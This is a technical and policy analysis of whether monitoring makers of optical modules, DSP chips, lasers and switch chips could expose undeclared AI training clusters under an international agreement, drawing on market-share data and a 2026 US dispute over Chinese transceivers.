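# Monitoring DSP chips, lasers and switch chips instead of optical modules to detect undeclared AI clusters

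## What a cluster's optical links and switches are made of

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors, called AI chips, joined by a fast network so they can work on one job, such as training a language model. Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or oversee these clusters. Such an agreement needs a way to find an *undeclared cluster*, meaning one that is big enough to fall under the rules but that its owner has not reported. Most proposals rely on finding the AI chips. But a big cluster also needs optical links, which carry data between machines as light, and switches, which direct the data, and the firms that sell these parts know something about who buys them.

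A verifier who suspects an undeclared cluster could monitor the firms that assemble *transceiver modules*, the pluggable devices at each end of a fibre that turn electrical signals into light and back. It could instead monitor the firms that make the chips and lasers inside the modules and the chips inside the switches. There are fewer of these suppliers to monitor, but they know less about the final buyer than the module makers do. No published proposal seems to compare the two options, so the comparison here relies on engineering facts, company documents and a fair amount of inference.

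Optical parts are useful for detecting AI clusters because the clusters use so many of them. In an ordinary data centre, each rack of servers has its own switch, and short copper cables make most of the connections. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* describes a different layout for AI, with the first switch at the end of the row. The longer distances require optics both between servers and switches and between switches. According to Marvell's *Optical DSPs*, copper cannot carry data at these speeds much beyond 10 metres. In *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, Gilad Shainer (2025), who runs networking at Nvidia, says the transceivers for 100,000 servers draw 2.3 megawatts in a traditional cloud data centre and 40 megawatts in an AI cluster. Nvidia was promoting a product that cuts this power, so the figures probably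 show the gap at its widest, but even a quarter of that gap would be large.

Small clusters can be built without optical links. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which copper cables can connect, so purchases of optical parts would not reveal a cluster near that threshold.

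### The path of one bit

When an AI chip in one server sends data to an AI chip in another, the data first goes to the network card in its own server. An optical module plugged into that card sends the data down a fibre as light, and a second module, in the front panel of a switch, turns the light back into an electrical signal. The switch chip reads the destination and picks an outgoing port. The data then passes through a third module, a second fibre and a fourth module before it reaches the other server's network card and the AI chip behind it. A route through one switch therefore uses four modules and one switch chip. Large clusters arrange their switches in tiers, and every further switch on the route adds a fibre and two modules.

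The hardest part of the signal's path is electrical and very short. SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* puts the module's socket 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip or AI chip. According to NVIDIA, a channel running at 200 gigabits per second can lose up to 22 decibels along the circuit board and connectors. A 22-decibel loss leaves less than one per cent of the signal's power.

The *digital signal processor*, or DSP, is the chip in the module that repairs this damage. Its job is harder because fast links use an encoding called PAM4. Juniper's *Know Your 1.6T Transceiver* explains that each PAM4 pulse takes one of four levels and so carries two bits, which lets a 200-gigabit channel run at about 100 billion pulses a second instead of 200 billion. The levels sit close together, so a little noise can turn one into its neighbour. The DSP recovers the timing of the incoming pulses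 and undoes their distortion. It also takes part in error correction, in which the sender adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair mistakes without requesting the data again. On the side that faces the fibre, it pre-shapes the outgoing signal to offset the faults of the optics. The DSP is electronic throughout, and Marvell's *Inside the 1.6T DR8 PIC* describes it as conditioning the signal before a separate photonic chip converts it into light, though Marvell's marketing loosely credits DSPs with the conversion itself.

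Optical modules put data on laser light in two main ways. An *electro-absorption modulated laser* (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one chip. The laser shines constantly, and the modulator acts as a very fast shutter that varies how much light gets out. A *continuous-wave* (CW) laser gives only steady light, and a separate *silicon photonics* chip imprints the data. Silicon photonics means optical circuits made in silicon, which can guide and modulate light but need a laser made of another material to produce it. Both kinds of laser are usually made of the semiconductor indium phosphide, and Lumentum's *CW Lasers for Silicon Photonics Transceivers* states that the company builds its CW lasers on the same indium phosphide platform as its EMLs. At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, and an amplifier turns the current into a voltage that the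 second module's DSP can process.

The switch chip moves data between its ports and does none of this optical work. Its key properties are total capacity and *radix*, the number of ports. Nvidia's Spectrum-6, a recent example, handles 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second each.

### The parts in one module

The fastest modules in common use carry 1.6 terabits per second over eight parallel channels, or *lanes*, of 200 gigabits each. According to Juniper, such a module contains a DSP, eight drivers (which amplify the electrical signal), eight modulators, eight photodetectors and eight receiving amplifiers.

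One DSP normally serves all eight lanes. All About Circuits' *Broadcom Unveils 200G Per Lane DSP PHYs to Bolster AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes a Broadcom chip that handles the full 1.6 terabits and can drive either EMLs or silicon photonics. Marvell's *Spica Gen2 Product Brief* describes an eight-lane DSP from the previous generation, which runs at 100 gigabits a lane and is used in 800-gigabit modules. A count of DSPs is therefore close to a count of modules, provided the monitor knows the DSP model and hence the module's speed. The other electronics are worse markers. Broadcom's product director told All About Circuits that the DSP, the driver and the receiving amplifier used to be three separate components, and that the company had now moved the driver into the DSP. Anyone counting drivers would have seen orders for them disappear while the number of modules rose.

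In two designs, optical ports do not have their own DSPs. *Linear-drive optics* are modules that have no DSP and rely on the switch chip to condition the signal. *Co-packaged optics* replace the pluggable module with optical parts right beside the switch chip. NVIDIA gives the electrical loss in this design as about 4 decibels, which leaves roughly 40 per cent of the signal's power.

Lasers are harder to count, and makers' documents give different numbers. A 1.6-terabit module that uses EMLs should need eight, since each EML has its own modulator and can serve only one lane. Mitsubishi Electric, which makes EMLs, stated in 2023 that four of its chips in one transceiver give 800 gigabits and eight give 1.6 terabits. Shainer's slides also show eight lasers per 1.6 terabits in a pluggable module. Marvell's *Silicon Photonics Comes of Age*, a write-up of a talk from 2024, lists four EMLs for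 eight 200-gigabit channels, which looks like a mistake because four EMLs at that speed would provide only 800 gigabits.

The number of CW lasers in a module varies by product, because one steady beam can feed several modulators. In Marvell's article, four channels share a laser, so a 1.6-terabit module has two. The photonic chip described in Converge Digest's *OpenLight Samples 1.6Tbps Silicon Photonics PIC with Integrated Lasers and Modulators* has four lasers for its eight modulators. *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025), a research paper on faster links, notes that designs with a separate fibre for each channel can run eight channels from one or two lasers.

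Estimating network size from laser sales requires knowing the type of laser and the module design. 8,000 EMLs would equip 1,000 modules of 1.6 terabits, while the same number of CW lasers would equip 2,000 modules of OpenLight's design or 4,000 of the design Marvell describes. OpenLight's lasers are also built into the photonic chip, so a module maker that uses the chip need not buy separate lasers.

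According to Shainer, one 102.4-terabit switch with co-packaged optics replaces 64 transceivers. A switch of that size filled with pluggable modules would need 64 DSPs and either 512 EMLs or 128 CW lasers (two per module), counting only the switch's end of the fibres. A monitor who loses track of one switch chip therefore misses as much network capacity as one who loses track of 64 DSPs.

### Who makes the parts and who buys them

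*Chip designers* such as Marvell and Broadcom design DSPs and switch chips, and usually have a *foundry* manufacture them. Photonic chips can be made the same way. For example, OpenLight designs photonic chips that Tower Semiconductor makes, and OpenLight (2026) reported sending samples of its next chip to several transceiver manufacturers. Lasers, the remaining critical part, come from laser makers such as Lumentum.

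All these parts go to the module maker. One of the largest is the Chinese firm Zhongji Innolight. The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026) reports that it relies on upstream suppliers for optical and electrical chips. Its five biggest customers bring in 75 per cent of its revenue, so most of its sales go to buyers it must know well.

| Layer | What it ships | Buyers its sales records would normally name |
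|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | DSPs, switch chips, photonic chips | Module makers, switch builders, distributors |
| Chip foundry | Manufactured chips or wafers | Chip designers |
| Laser fab | EMLs, CW lasers | Module makers, distributors |
| Module maker | Transceiver modules | Data-centre owners, switch builders, other brands |
| Switch builder | Switches, sometimes with modules | Data-centre owners, resellers |
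| Data-centre owner | Nothing further | None; this is the party that should have declared the cluster |

The right-hand column is an inference from who trades with whom, and some companies span several rows. Nvidia designs switch chips, builds switches and sells network cards. Juniper builds switches and sells modules under its own product numbers. Module makers tend to know who the buyer is, but there are a good many exceptions. Some assemble modules to order for another brand, which then knows which data centre each module ends up in, while the assembler may not.

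### Cutting off supply and observing it

People who write about chip supply chains often look for chokepoints, but the best chokepoint may not be the best place to monitor supply. Supply can be cut off where few firms make a part, buyers have no substitute, and a new maker would need years to catch up. Monitoring requires records that connect a part to the place where it ends up, and the number of parts has to give some indication of the cluster's size.

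A supplier that could cut off a component may know little about who ends up using it. If the only foundries able to make a leading DSP stopped making it, every module maker that depended on it would run short. But a verifier would learn almost nothing about a hidden cluster from a foundry's order book, because the foundry's customer is the chip designer. Module makers have less control over supply, since a buyer refused by one can try another, but the one that takes the order learns who placed it, how many modules they want and where to send them.

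DSP designers fall somewhere in between. There are few of them, which helps with both jobs, but they know at most which module maker bought their chips, and often not even that. PolicyRisk, a website that collects the risks companies disclose in their filings, reports that a single distributor accounted for 37 per cent of Marvell's revenue in its fiscal year 2026, up from 24 per cent two years before. The filing does not report DSP sales separately, so it does not show how many DSPs go through the distributor, but it does show that a large chip designer may have to ask someone else where its products went.

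Cutting off supply can also make sales harder to observe. A buyer who expects to be refused has a reason to use a front company or a smuggler, and those sales leave false records or none. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. If governments put similar controls on DSPs or switch chips, records would probably get worse for the buyers a verifier cares about. This is a reason to decide early whether a given layer will be used to observe sales or to cut off supply.

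### Suppliers in published verification proposals

Writers on verification propose both export controls and requests for sales records without considering whether the same firms suit both. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an agreement that includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. In a separate appendix on finding existing chips, they ask for several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors. They do not list makers of modules, lasers, DSPs or switch chips, though their reasoning would also apply to those firms. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through some traceable channel, and inspectors could check samples of the records without reading them all.

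*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for sudden imports of AI chips "or other critical components" beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases. It does not specify the other components, which could include network parts. The precedent it gives is Blue Lantern, under which the US State Department checks commercial arms exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The check after delivery would be the most useful for optical modules, since an inspector can see whether they are in the data centre that supposedly ordered them. The paper also lists ways to evade its methods, including local manufacture to avoid customs records and shell companies to avoid financial monitoring. Both would work just as well for network parts.

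*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the most explicit treatment of suppliers, and the least encouraging. It describes six main layers of verification and 15 supplementary mechanisms, which Baker and colleagues rank lower because each looks either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent even when done well. "Information from data center suppliers" is one of the 15. It gets two sentences, one of them about the many specialised components data centres have besides AI chips. Upstream monitoring of network parts would belong in this class, and nothing about how a module is built changes that. But they give a reason to want such mechanisms anyway, which is that the effort to get round one can expose a violator to another. For example, an underwater data centre is hidden from satellites, but its owner has to hire one of the few companies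 that know how to build one, and people at that company may talk. Baker and colleagues also count suppliers' staff among the possible whistleblowers missing from lists of AI developers. An owner who buys modules through intermediaries adds more potential whistleblowers with each one.

Two of these works give network hardware a prominent role, but they use it to monitor or restrict data centres that inspectors already know about, not to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues would attach taps to the links between AI chips to check what a declared cluster is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest letting small groups of chips (for example, 128) exchange data freely within the group while strictly limiting the data that flows in and out, so that each group could answer users' queries but not efficiently join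 a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart also give three reasons for tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres, and some apply to network parts better than others. The first is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch. The supply chain for DSPs and switch chips may be similarly narrow. The second is that a violator could split a training run across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips, and each site would draw about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out. Such a site would probably still need optical links inside it, so tracking parts could reveal it even if its power use did not. The third is that an agreement would regulate AI chips themselves. This reason applies less well to network parts, because ordinary cloud companies also buy modules and switches, and a suspicious order proves only that someone is building a fast network.

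## How to compare the layers, and how module makers score

A verifier needs to pick the suppliers whose records narrow the search most. Published proposals give no criteria for that choice. The six tests below are an attempt to provide some, based on how a verifier would use the records.

1. How few firms make the part, and which governments have authority over them? Every extra firm means another set of books to check, and a firm whose government has not joined the agreement may refuse to open them.
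2. How many units does a cluster need? The more it needs, the bigger the hole an unreported cluster leaves in the accounts.
3. Does the maker know the final user? If not, the verifier has to trace the part through every firm in between.
4. How much of the output goes to AI clusters? If most of it goes elsewhere, most large orders are false alarms.
5. How fast could a buyer qualify another supplier, meaning test its parts and approve them for use? A buyer who can switch within weeks can simply avoid a monitored firm.
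6. Can an inspector identify the part on site? Sales records are worth much more if someone can check them against the equipment in a building.

No layer needs to pass all six tests. Knowing the final user probably matters most for finding a hidden cluster, while slow qualification probably matters most for cutting off supply.

### Counting firms and countries

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

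Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Zhongji Innolight took about 27 per cent of the world's revenue from data-centre transceivers in 2025, the American firm Coherent 17 per cent and Lumentum 6 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to 729 + 289 + 36 = 1,054. Counterpoint ranks Eoptolink, a Chinese firm, third, so its share should lie between 6 and 17 per cent. Eoptolink and smaller makers took the other half of the revenue. If Eoptolink had 6 per cent and tiny firms had the rest, the index is about 1,090. If three more firms had 17, 17 and 16 per cent, it is about 1,890, the highest value consistent with the ranking. By this rough calculation, module making is moderately concentrated, and at most just over the American threshold.

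Grouping the shares by country instead of by firm raises the index. Counterpoint Research puts Chinese makers' share of revenue at about 60 per cent, which alone contributes 3,600. Coherent and Lumentum, both American, have a combined 23 per cent, which adds 23² = 529. The index by country is therefore at least 4,100, and it would reach 5,200 if American firms had all the non-Chinese revenue. A verifier would have to deal with many firms, but China's government could grant or refuse access to the records of most of the industry.

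The index was designed to judge competition, and it can mislead a monitor. Two equal firms give an index of 5,000. One firm with 70 per cent of the market and thirty firms with 1 per cent each give almost the same index, 4,930, but a monitor would need records from 31 firms instead of two. A buyer trying to avoid detection would also prefer the small firms. It therefore helps to count the firms needed to cover most of the output. Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink and Lumentum together account for between 56 and 67 per cent of revenue, so at least 33 per cent goes to other makers.

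### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for China's position in optical module making range from just over half to four fifths, mostly because they count different things. The market research firm TrendForce estimates factory capacity, as reported by I-Connect007. Stanciuc's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) repeats a count of leading firms by LightCounting, which tracks the optics market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) gives a similar count.

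| China's position | What the figure measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly two thirds | Units supplied | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60% | Revenue from data-centre modules | Counterpoint Research |
| About 56% | Contract manufacturing capacity, forecast for 2026 | I-Connect007 |
| Seven of the top ten | Number of firms in a ranking | Stanciuc |
| Eight of the top ten | Number of firms in a ranking | Foundation for American Innovation |

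Counterpoint's two figures for Chinese firms, 60 per cent of revenue and 66.7 per cent of units, are consistent if Chinese modules are cheaper on average. The average Chinese module brings in about three quarters as much revenue as the average module from elsewhere (60/66.7 compared with 40/33.3). That could mean lower prices for the same product or a larger proportion of slow modules. The difference matters to a monitor because, if Chinese firms sell more slow modules, their share of units overstates their share of network capacity.

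TrendForce's 56 per cent describes what factories could assemble, regardless of orders. TrendForce estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink and a third exporter, Cambridge Industries Group, account for 46 points of world capacity. The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) calls the 56 per cent a "global market share". This is an easy mistake but a bad one for a monitor, because capacity indicates how many modules a country could make without importing any, while market share indicates how many sales records there should be.

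Counting the Chinese firms in a top ten doesn't measure volume, because the tenth firm could be a twentieth the size of the first. LightCounting's ranking for 2023, as printed by Lightwave, was Innolight, Coherent, Huawei, Cisco, Accelink, Hisense, Eoptolink, HGGenuine, Source Photonics and Marvell. Seven of these are Chinese if Source Photonics is counted as Chinese, as Counterpoint does. The foundation's count of eight may come from a different year or a different view of who owns a firm.

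Mixing the measures gives wrong answers. Subtracting Innolight's 27 per cent of revenue from China's two thirds of units would suggest that the other Chinese firms had 40 per cent of the market, but by revenue they had 33 per cent. A concentration index that used revenue for one firm, units for another and capacity for a third could easily include shares that add up to more than 100 per cent.

The shares also depend on module speed. According to Cignal AI (2026), another market research firm, Innolight shipped the most 800-gigabit modules in the third quarter of 2025, though Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia were catching up. Newswav's *From optical modules to chips*, an article celebrating China's role in the AI supply chain, credits Innolight with over 40 per cent of 800-gigabit modules and an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of 1.6-terabit modules. If the second estimate is right, Innolight alone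 would add between 2,500 and 4,900 points to the index for the fastest modules. The range is wide and the source is weak, but a new speed would plausibly start with few suppliers. The market for older modules is probably much more fragmented.

These market positions change quickly. LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter* reported that Innolight and Coherent each had close to $1.4 billion in transceiver sales in 2022, and suggested that Cisco and Huawei might lead the market by the end of the decade. Three years later, Innolight was well ahead of Coherent in data-centre modules. A list of firms to monitor would need updating every year or so.

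### How many modules, and who buys them

The Foundation for American Innovation says a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips contains nearly 18,500 transceivers, but such clusters vary in size, so a figure per AI chip is more useful. If each AI chip has one 800-gigabit link to the network, all links are optical, and each tier of switches can pass on all the traffic it receives from below, then each chip accounts for one link per tier, with a module at each end. A network with two tiers of switches therefore needs four modules per chip, and one with three tiers needs six.

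One of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart worried about would need only two tiers of 128-port switches, which can connect up to 8,192 chips (128 × 128 ÷ 2). It would therefore use 20,000 modules. If the switches used 1.6-terabit modules that each served two ports, the same network would need 12,500. Inspectors should therefore record every module's speed as well as the number of modules.

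The 20,000 modules in the 5,000-chip site are a tiny part of the market. Cignal AI expects the yearly market for data-centre modules of 400 gigabits and above to approach $30 billion by 2029, with average prices below 40 cents per gigabit. At 40 cents, $30 billion buys about 94 million 800-gigabit modules. The site's modules would cost about $6.4 million and make up 0.02 per cent of that number. Errors in industry totals are far larger than that, so a verifier could not find the site by comparing world production with declared clusters and would need data on individual orders.

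Module makers have good records of individual orders, at least for their biggest customers. LightCounting notes that Innolight, Eoptolink and HGG sell directly to cloud companies. Lightwave reports that demand from Amazon, Google and Meta is so great that LightCounting treats each company almost as its own market segment.

But a verifier would already know about these customers. A front company that wanted 20,000 modules would be a small account by comparison, and might buy through a reseller. Modules sold under another brand leave another gap, possibly a large one. Cignal AI counts Nvidia among the leading suppliers of 800-gigabit modules, and Lightwave names Innolight, Coherent, Fabrinet and TFC as Nvidia's suppliers. Module makers probably still do better on this test than firms further up the chain, but a verifier would also need records from the brands and resellers.

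It is harder to tell how much of the output goes to AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that telecoms firms, energy providers and ordinary businesses depend on transceivers too. Filtering by speed is an obvious option, since demand for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules comes largely from AI, but it works badly for China. Counterpoint reports that American export controls on AI chips have limited Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters, which use 100- and 400-gigabit modules, and that the leading Chinese makers earn over 90 per cent of their 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit revenue abroad. Monitoring only the faster modules would produce fewer false alarms but could miss a hidden Chinese cluster altogether. Including the slower ones would bring in a great many ordinary data centres.

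The location of a module maker's factories matters as well as its nationality. According to Counterpoint, Innolight and Eoptolink have built large production lines in Thailand, and they often assemble, test and ship modules for American customers in Southeast Asia. Thai officials could count what leaves those factories even if China stayed outside an agreement, but they would see little of what Chinese makers sell at home. The foundation's figures for 2024 give a rough idea of how much they would miss, with Innolight earning 13 per cent of its revenue inside China and Eoptolink 22 per cent.

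Modules do well on the last test, because they plug into the front of a switch and an inspector can pull one out. The label gives a model and serial number, and a small memory inside the module holds similar information, which the switch can display. Neither proves origin, because resellers rewrite the memory so that modules will work in another brand's switches, and labels are easy to print. An inspector could compare serial numbers with the maker's shipping records and open a few modules to check the DSP. There seems to be no published trial of these checks, so it is unclear how often a careful forgery would get through.

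### The American attempt to restrict Chinese modules

In 2026 the US government considered banning new Chinese modules, and the dispute that followed is the best available evidence on how fast anyone could replace the main makers. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) summarises the Reuters report that made the plan public in August. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. The ban was meant to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, planting malware or disrupting data centres, and was unrelated to verification. Officials hoped to publish it within the year, but could still change or shelve it.

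The US government had already added Innolight in June to a list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Innolight rejected the designation, according to Electronics360. It responded to the August report by saying that the FCC had issued no such document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

A separate FCC rule caused some confusion because it appeared at about the same time and also dealt with components. It is part of *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order the FCC adopted in July. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a security risk, and it refuses to authorise new equipment from listed companies such as Huawei. Under the new rule, it also refuses devices from other makers if they contain a "logic-bearing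 hardware component" from a listed company and it would have refused the device had that company made it. The definition is very broad and includes any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. Modules with a DSP far exceed that threshold, since they run at tens of billions of pulses a second.

Most Chinese modules nevertheless fell outside the rule (Lee and Cheng, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, September 2026), probably because it depends on who made the component. The military list that named Innolight is separate from the Covered List. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* described adding Innolight and Eoptolink to the Covered List as one way the FCC might carry out the import ban, which implies that neither was on it in August. Huawei, third in LightCounting's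 2023 ranking, is on the Covered List. The rule was in force by December, although law firms disagree about when it took effect. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) gives 8 September and Pillsbury (2026) gives 13 October.

The argument over record-keeping may be the most useful part of the rule for a verifier. Several companies and trade groups objected that tracking the origin of every component was impractical. The FCC disagreed because many firms already keep hardware bills of materials, which list the parts in a product. According to Lerman Senter, it has now proposed that applicants for certification submit such lists, including who produced each component and where. If modules fell under that requirement, the lists would show which DSP and which lasers each model contains. A verifier needs that information to convert laser sales into numbers of modules.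 The lists would not record how many modules a firm had sold, or to whom.

Microsoft and a few other firms met White House officials to oppose the import ban within weeks of the first news of it, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report from 11 November. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, warned that AI chips cloud companies had already bought could sit idle for lack of transceivers. By then officials were considering banning only modules of 3.2 terabits per second, and Morgan Stanley did not expect production of those to ramp up until 2028. In September some members of Congress had introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The FCC had still not commented publicly on the import ban, and there was no sign by early December that it had issued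 one.

The companies that predicted severe disruption had money at stake, so their estimates probably lean high. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network that a rushed effort to make modules in the United States would take two to three years, and one of them claimed that a ban would halt virtually all American data-centre construction. They thought moving the whole supply chain could take five to ten years. Counterpoint, which has less reason to exaggerate, concluded that Western makers could not absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. I-Connect007's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion* suggests this is partly because American optics firms have concentrated on expensive products for long-distance links and do not make the full range of standard modules.

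Even if the true figure is closer to one year than three, that is long enough to make Chinese module makers a chokepoint for American cloud companies. Although the US government had a strong security motive and full control of its imports, it leaned towards restricting a product that hardly anyone had started to make. Any agreement that relied on cutting off these makers would face the same opposition from their customers. Asking the makers for sales records would burden those customers much less, and nothing in the dispute suggests that it would be impractical.

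A buyer could still avoid a monitored maker despite the long replacement times, because those are the times needed to replace a whole country's supply. A hidden site with 5,000 AI chips needs its 20,000 modules only once. At least a third of the world's module revenue goes to firms outside the four that Counterpoint names, and one of those firms could probably fill the order from existing production lines. The buyer would still have to test the modules, but could do so less thoroughly than a cloud company, which qualifies a supplier for years of large orders. The buyer could test a few hundred samples, buy some spares and accept a higher failure rate.

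## DSP chips from Marvell and Broadcom

A hidden site could order its 20,000 modules from a small module maker that nobody monitors. That maker would still need 20,000 DSPs, and outside China only a few companies, nearly all American, could supply them. How much this helps a verifier depends on how hard the chips are to make and how much their designer knows about where they end up.

### What the DSP does to a signal

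A lane sold as 200 gigabits per second runs at 212.5, according to All About Circuits. At two bits per PAM4 pulse, the lane sends 106.25 billion pulses a second, and each lasts 9.4 trillionths of a second. An electrical signal travels about 1.4 millimetres along a circuit board in that time, so between 100 and 200 pulses are in transit at once on the 15 to 30 centimetres between a switch chip and a module's socket. A 100-gigabit lane sends pulses half as often, which gives the DSP twice as long to process each one.

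The pulses smear into one another as they travel, and undoing this is called *equalisation*. Suppose the four levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 30 per cent of each pulse leaks into the next. If the sender transmits a 3 and then a 1, the second pulse arrives as 1.9 (1 + 0.3 × 3), and a receiver that picked the nearest level would read it as a 2. A DSP that has already identified the 3 can subtract 0.9 and recover the 1. In practice, each pulse smears across many others, so the DSP has to account for many neighbouring pulses at once. It does similar work to pre-shape the outgoing signal. Broadcom's Sian2M, a DSP for 800-gigabit modules, combines 14 successive pulses to shape each one it sends.

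Some errors still remain, because with four levels instead of two the gap between neighbouring levels is only a third as wide. The usual error-correcting code for these links, KP4, adds 30 check symbols to every 514 symbols of data, which lets the receiver repair up to 15 wrong symbols in the block. The check symbols account for most of the extra 12.5 gigabits per second. The switches or network cards at the two ends can add the check symbols and correct the errors themselves, while the DSPs pass the check symbols through. Broadcom's DSPs can also correct errors inside the module, or add a second code just for the fibre.

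### Why DSP designers want 3-nanometre chips

An eight-lane DSP that used 14 pulses for each outgoing pulse, on both its electrical and optical sides, would do about 24 trillion multiplications a second (16 × 106.25 billion × 14) just to send data. The chip also has to convert the incoming analogue signal to digital form and convert the result back to analogue (Patel, 2023, *Marvell's DSP Dilemma*).

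The DSP sits in a module a couple of centimetres wide, so heat limits the design. Broadcom's product director told All About Circuits in 2025 that the company's 1.6-terabit designs had started at 28 watts. He expected 23 watts that year and less than 20 the next, and thought 10 would be very hard to reach. Smaller transistors use less energy for each operation, so designers pay for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Marvell says that moving to a 3-nanometre process and building the laser drivers into the DSP cuts power use by more than 20 per cent, according to Electronic Design. On Shainer's figure of 40 megawatts for the transceivers in a large AI cluster, a 20 per cent cut would save 8 megawatts, more than an entire 5,000-chip site would use.

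Very few foundries can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make them for outside customers, as does Intel on a smaller scale. Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, lists designs at 5, 3 and 2 nanometres and at "A14", TSMC's name for its 1.4-nanometre process, so TSMC probably makes at least some of Marvell's newest chips.

A foundry's records could give a verifier early warning of a rise in total production. Marvell typically places firm orders up to 26 weeks before it expects to deliver to its customer, and sometimes commits to supplies 52 weeks ahead. But at that point, nobody may have decided which module maker will get the chips.

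The foundry bottleneck is also less restrictive than it looks, because 200-gigabit lanes do not need a 3-nanometre chip. Sian2M runs them on a 5-nanometre process, and Marvell released its first DSP for such lanes in 2023, a year before its 3-nanometre line. The main drawback of older chips is that they use more power. If each of a hidden site's 20,000 modules drew 5 watts more than the best available, the site would need an extra 100 kilowatts, which is less than 2 per cent of its 6 megawatts. That difference might matter little to the site's owner, although it matters a great deal to a cloud company with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

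### Current products and market shares

Marvell and Broadcom both sell DSPs for 1.6-terabit modules. Converge Digest reported in early 2026 that Marvell was shipping its Ara chip in volume to cloud customers and was about to send out samples of several variants. Broadcom planned to start large-scale production of its Sian3 chip in the third quarter of 2025. Its newer Taurus chip doubles the speed of each optical lane (Burke, 2026, *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*), and Broadcom plans to mass-produce it by 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Broadcom to mass-produce 400G single-lane PAM4 DSP by 2027*).

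| DSP | Electrical lanes | Optical lanes | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell Ara | 8 × 200 gigabits | 8 × 200 gigabits | 3 nm | In volume by early 2026 |
| Marvell Ara T | 8 × 200 gigabits | 8 × 200 gigabits | 3 nm | Samples from early 2026 |
| Broadcom Sian3 | 8 × 200 gigabits | 8 × 200 gigabits | 3 nm | Volume production planned for late 2025 |
| Broadcom Taurus | 8 × 200 gigabits | 4 × 400 gigabits | 3 nm | Samples in March 2026, mass production by 2027 |

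Taurus makes lasers even harder to count, because a 1.6-terabit module built around it needs four EMLs instead of eight. The module still has one DSP, as does a module with Ara T, which saves power by processing only the outgoing signal while the switch or network card processes the incoming one.

Nobody seems to have published a well-founded figure for how Marvell and Broadcom divide the DSP market. On the investors' site Rallies, *Marvell Targets AI Interconnect Market with 60–80% 800G Module Dominance* gives Marvell 60 to 80 per cent of DSPs for 800-gigabit modules. BEP Research's investment newsletter *The Quiet Architect* puts Marvell's share of optical DSPs at roughly 70 per cent. Neither explains where its number comes from, and they may well share a source. LightCounting, Cignal AI and Dell'Oro, the research firms most likely to know the shares, do not appear to have published them.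 LightCounting's founder has commented in Marvell's press releases, but only to say that Marvell chips are essential to many high-speed links and, in a release reposted by Tele Info Today, that industry shipments of PAM4 DSPs should more than triple by 2029.

Marvell's data-centre revenue was $6.1 billion in the year to January 2026, and the company attributes roughly half of that, about $3 billion, to optical links. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* estimates Marvell's AI revenue at $4.23 billion, including $1.47 billion from custom AI chips. The remaining $2.76 billion is mostly from optical chips. Neither figure shows Marvell's share of the DSP market, because both include other products, such as amplifiers, and neither covers Broadcom's sales.

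The market is almost certainly concentrated, even if the investors' figures are too high. If Marvell had 60 to 80 per cent of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be between 3,600 and 6,800, compared with at most about 1,890 for module makers. A 43 per cent share for Marvell would alone put the index above the American threshold of 1,800.

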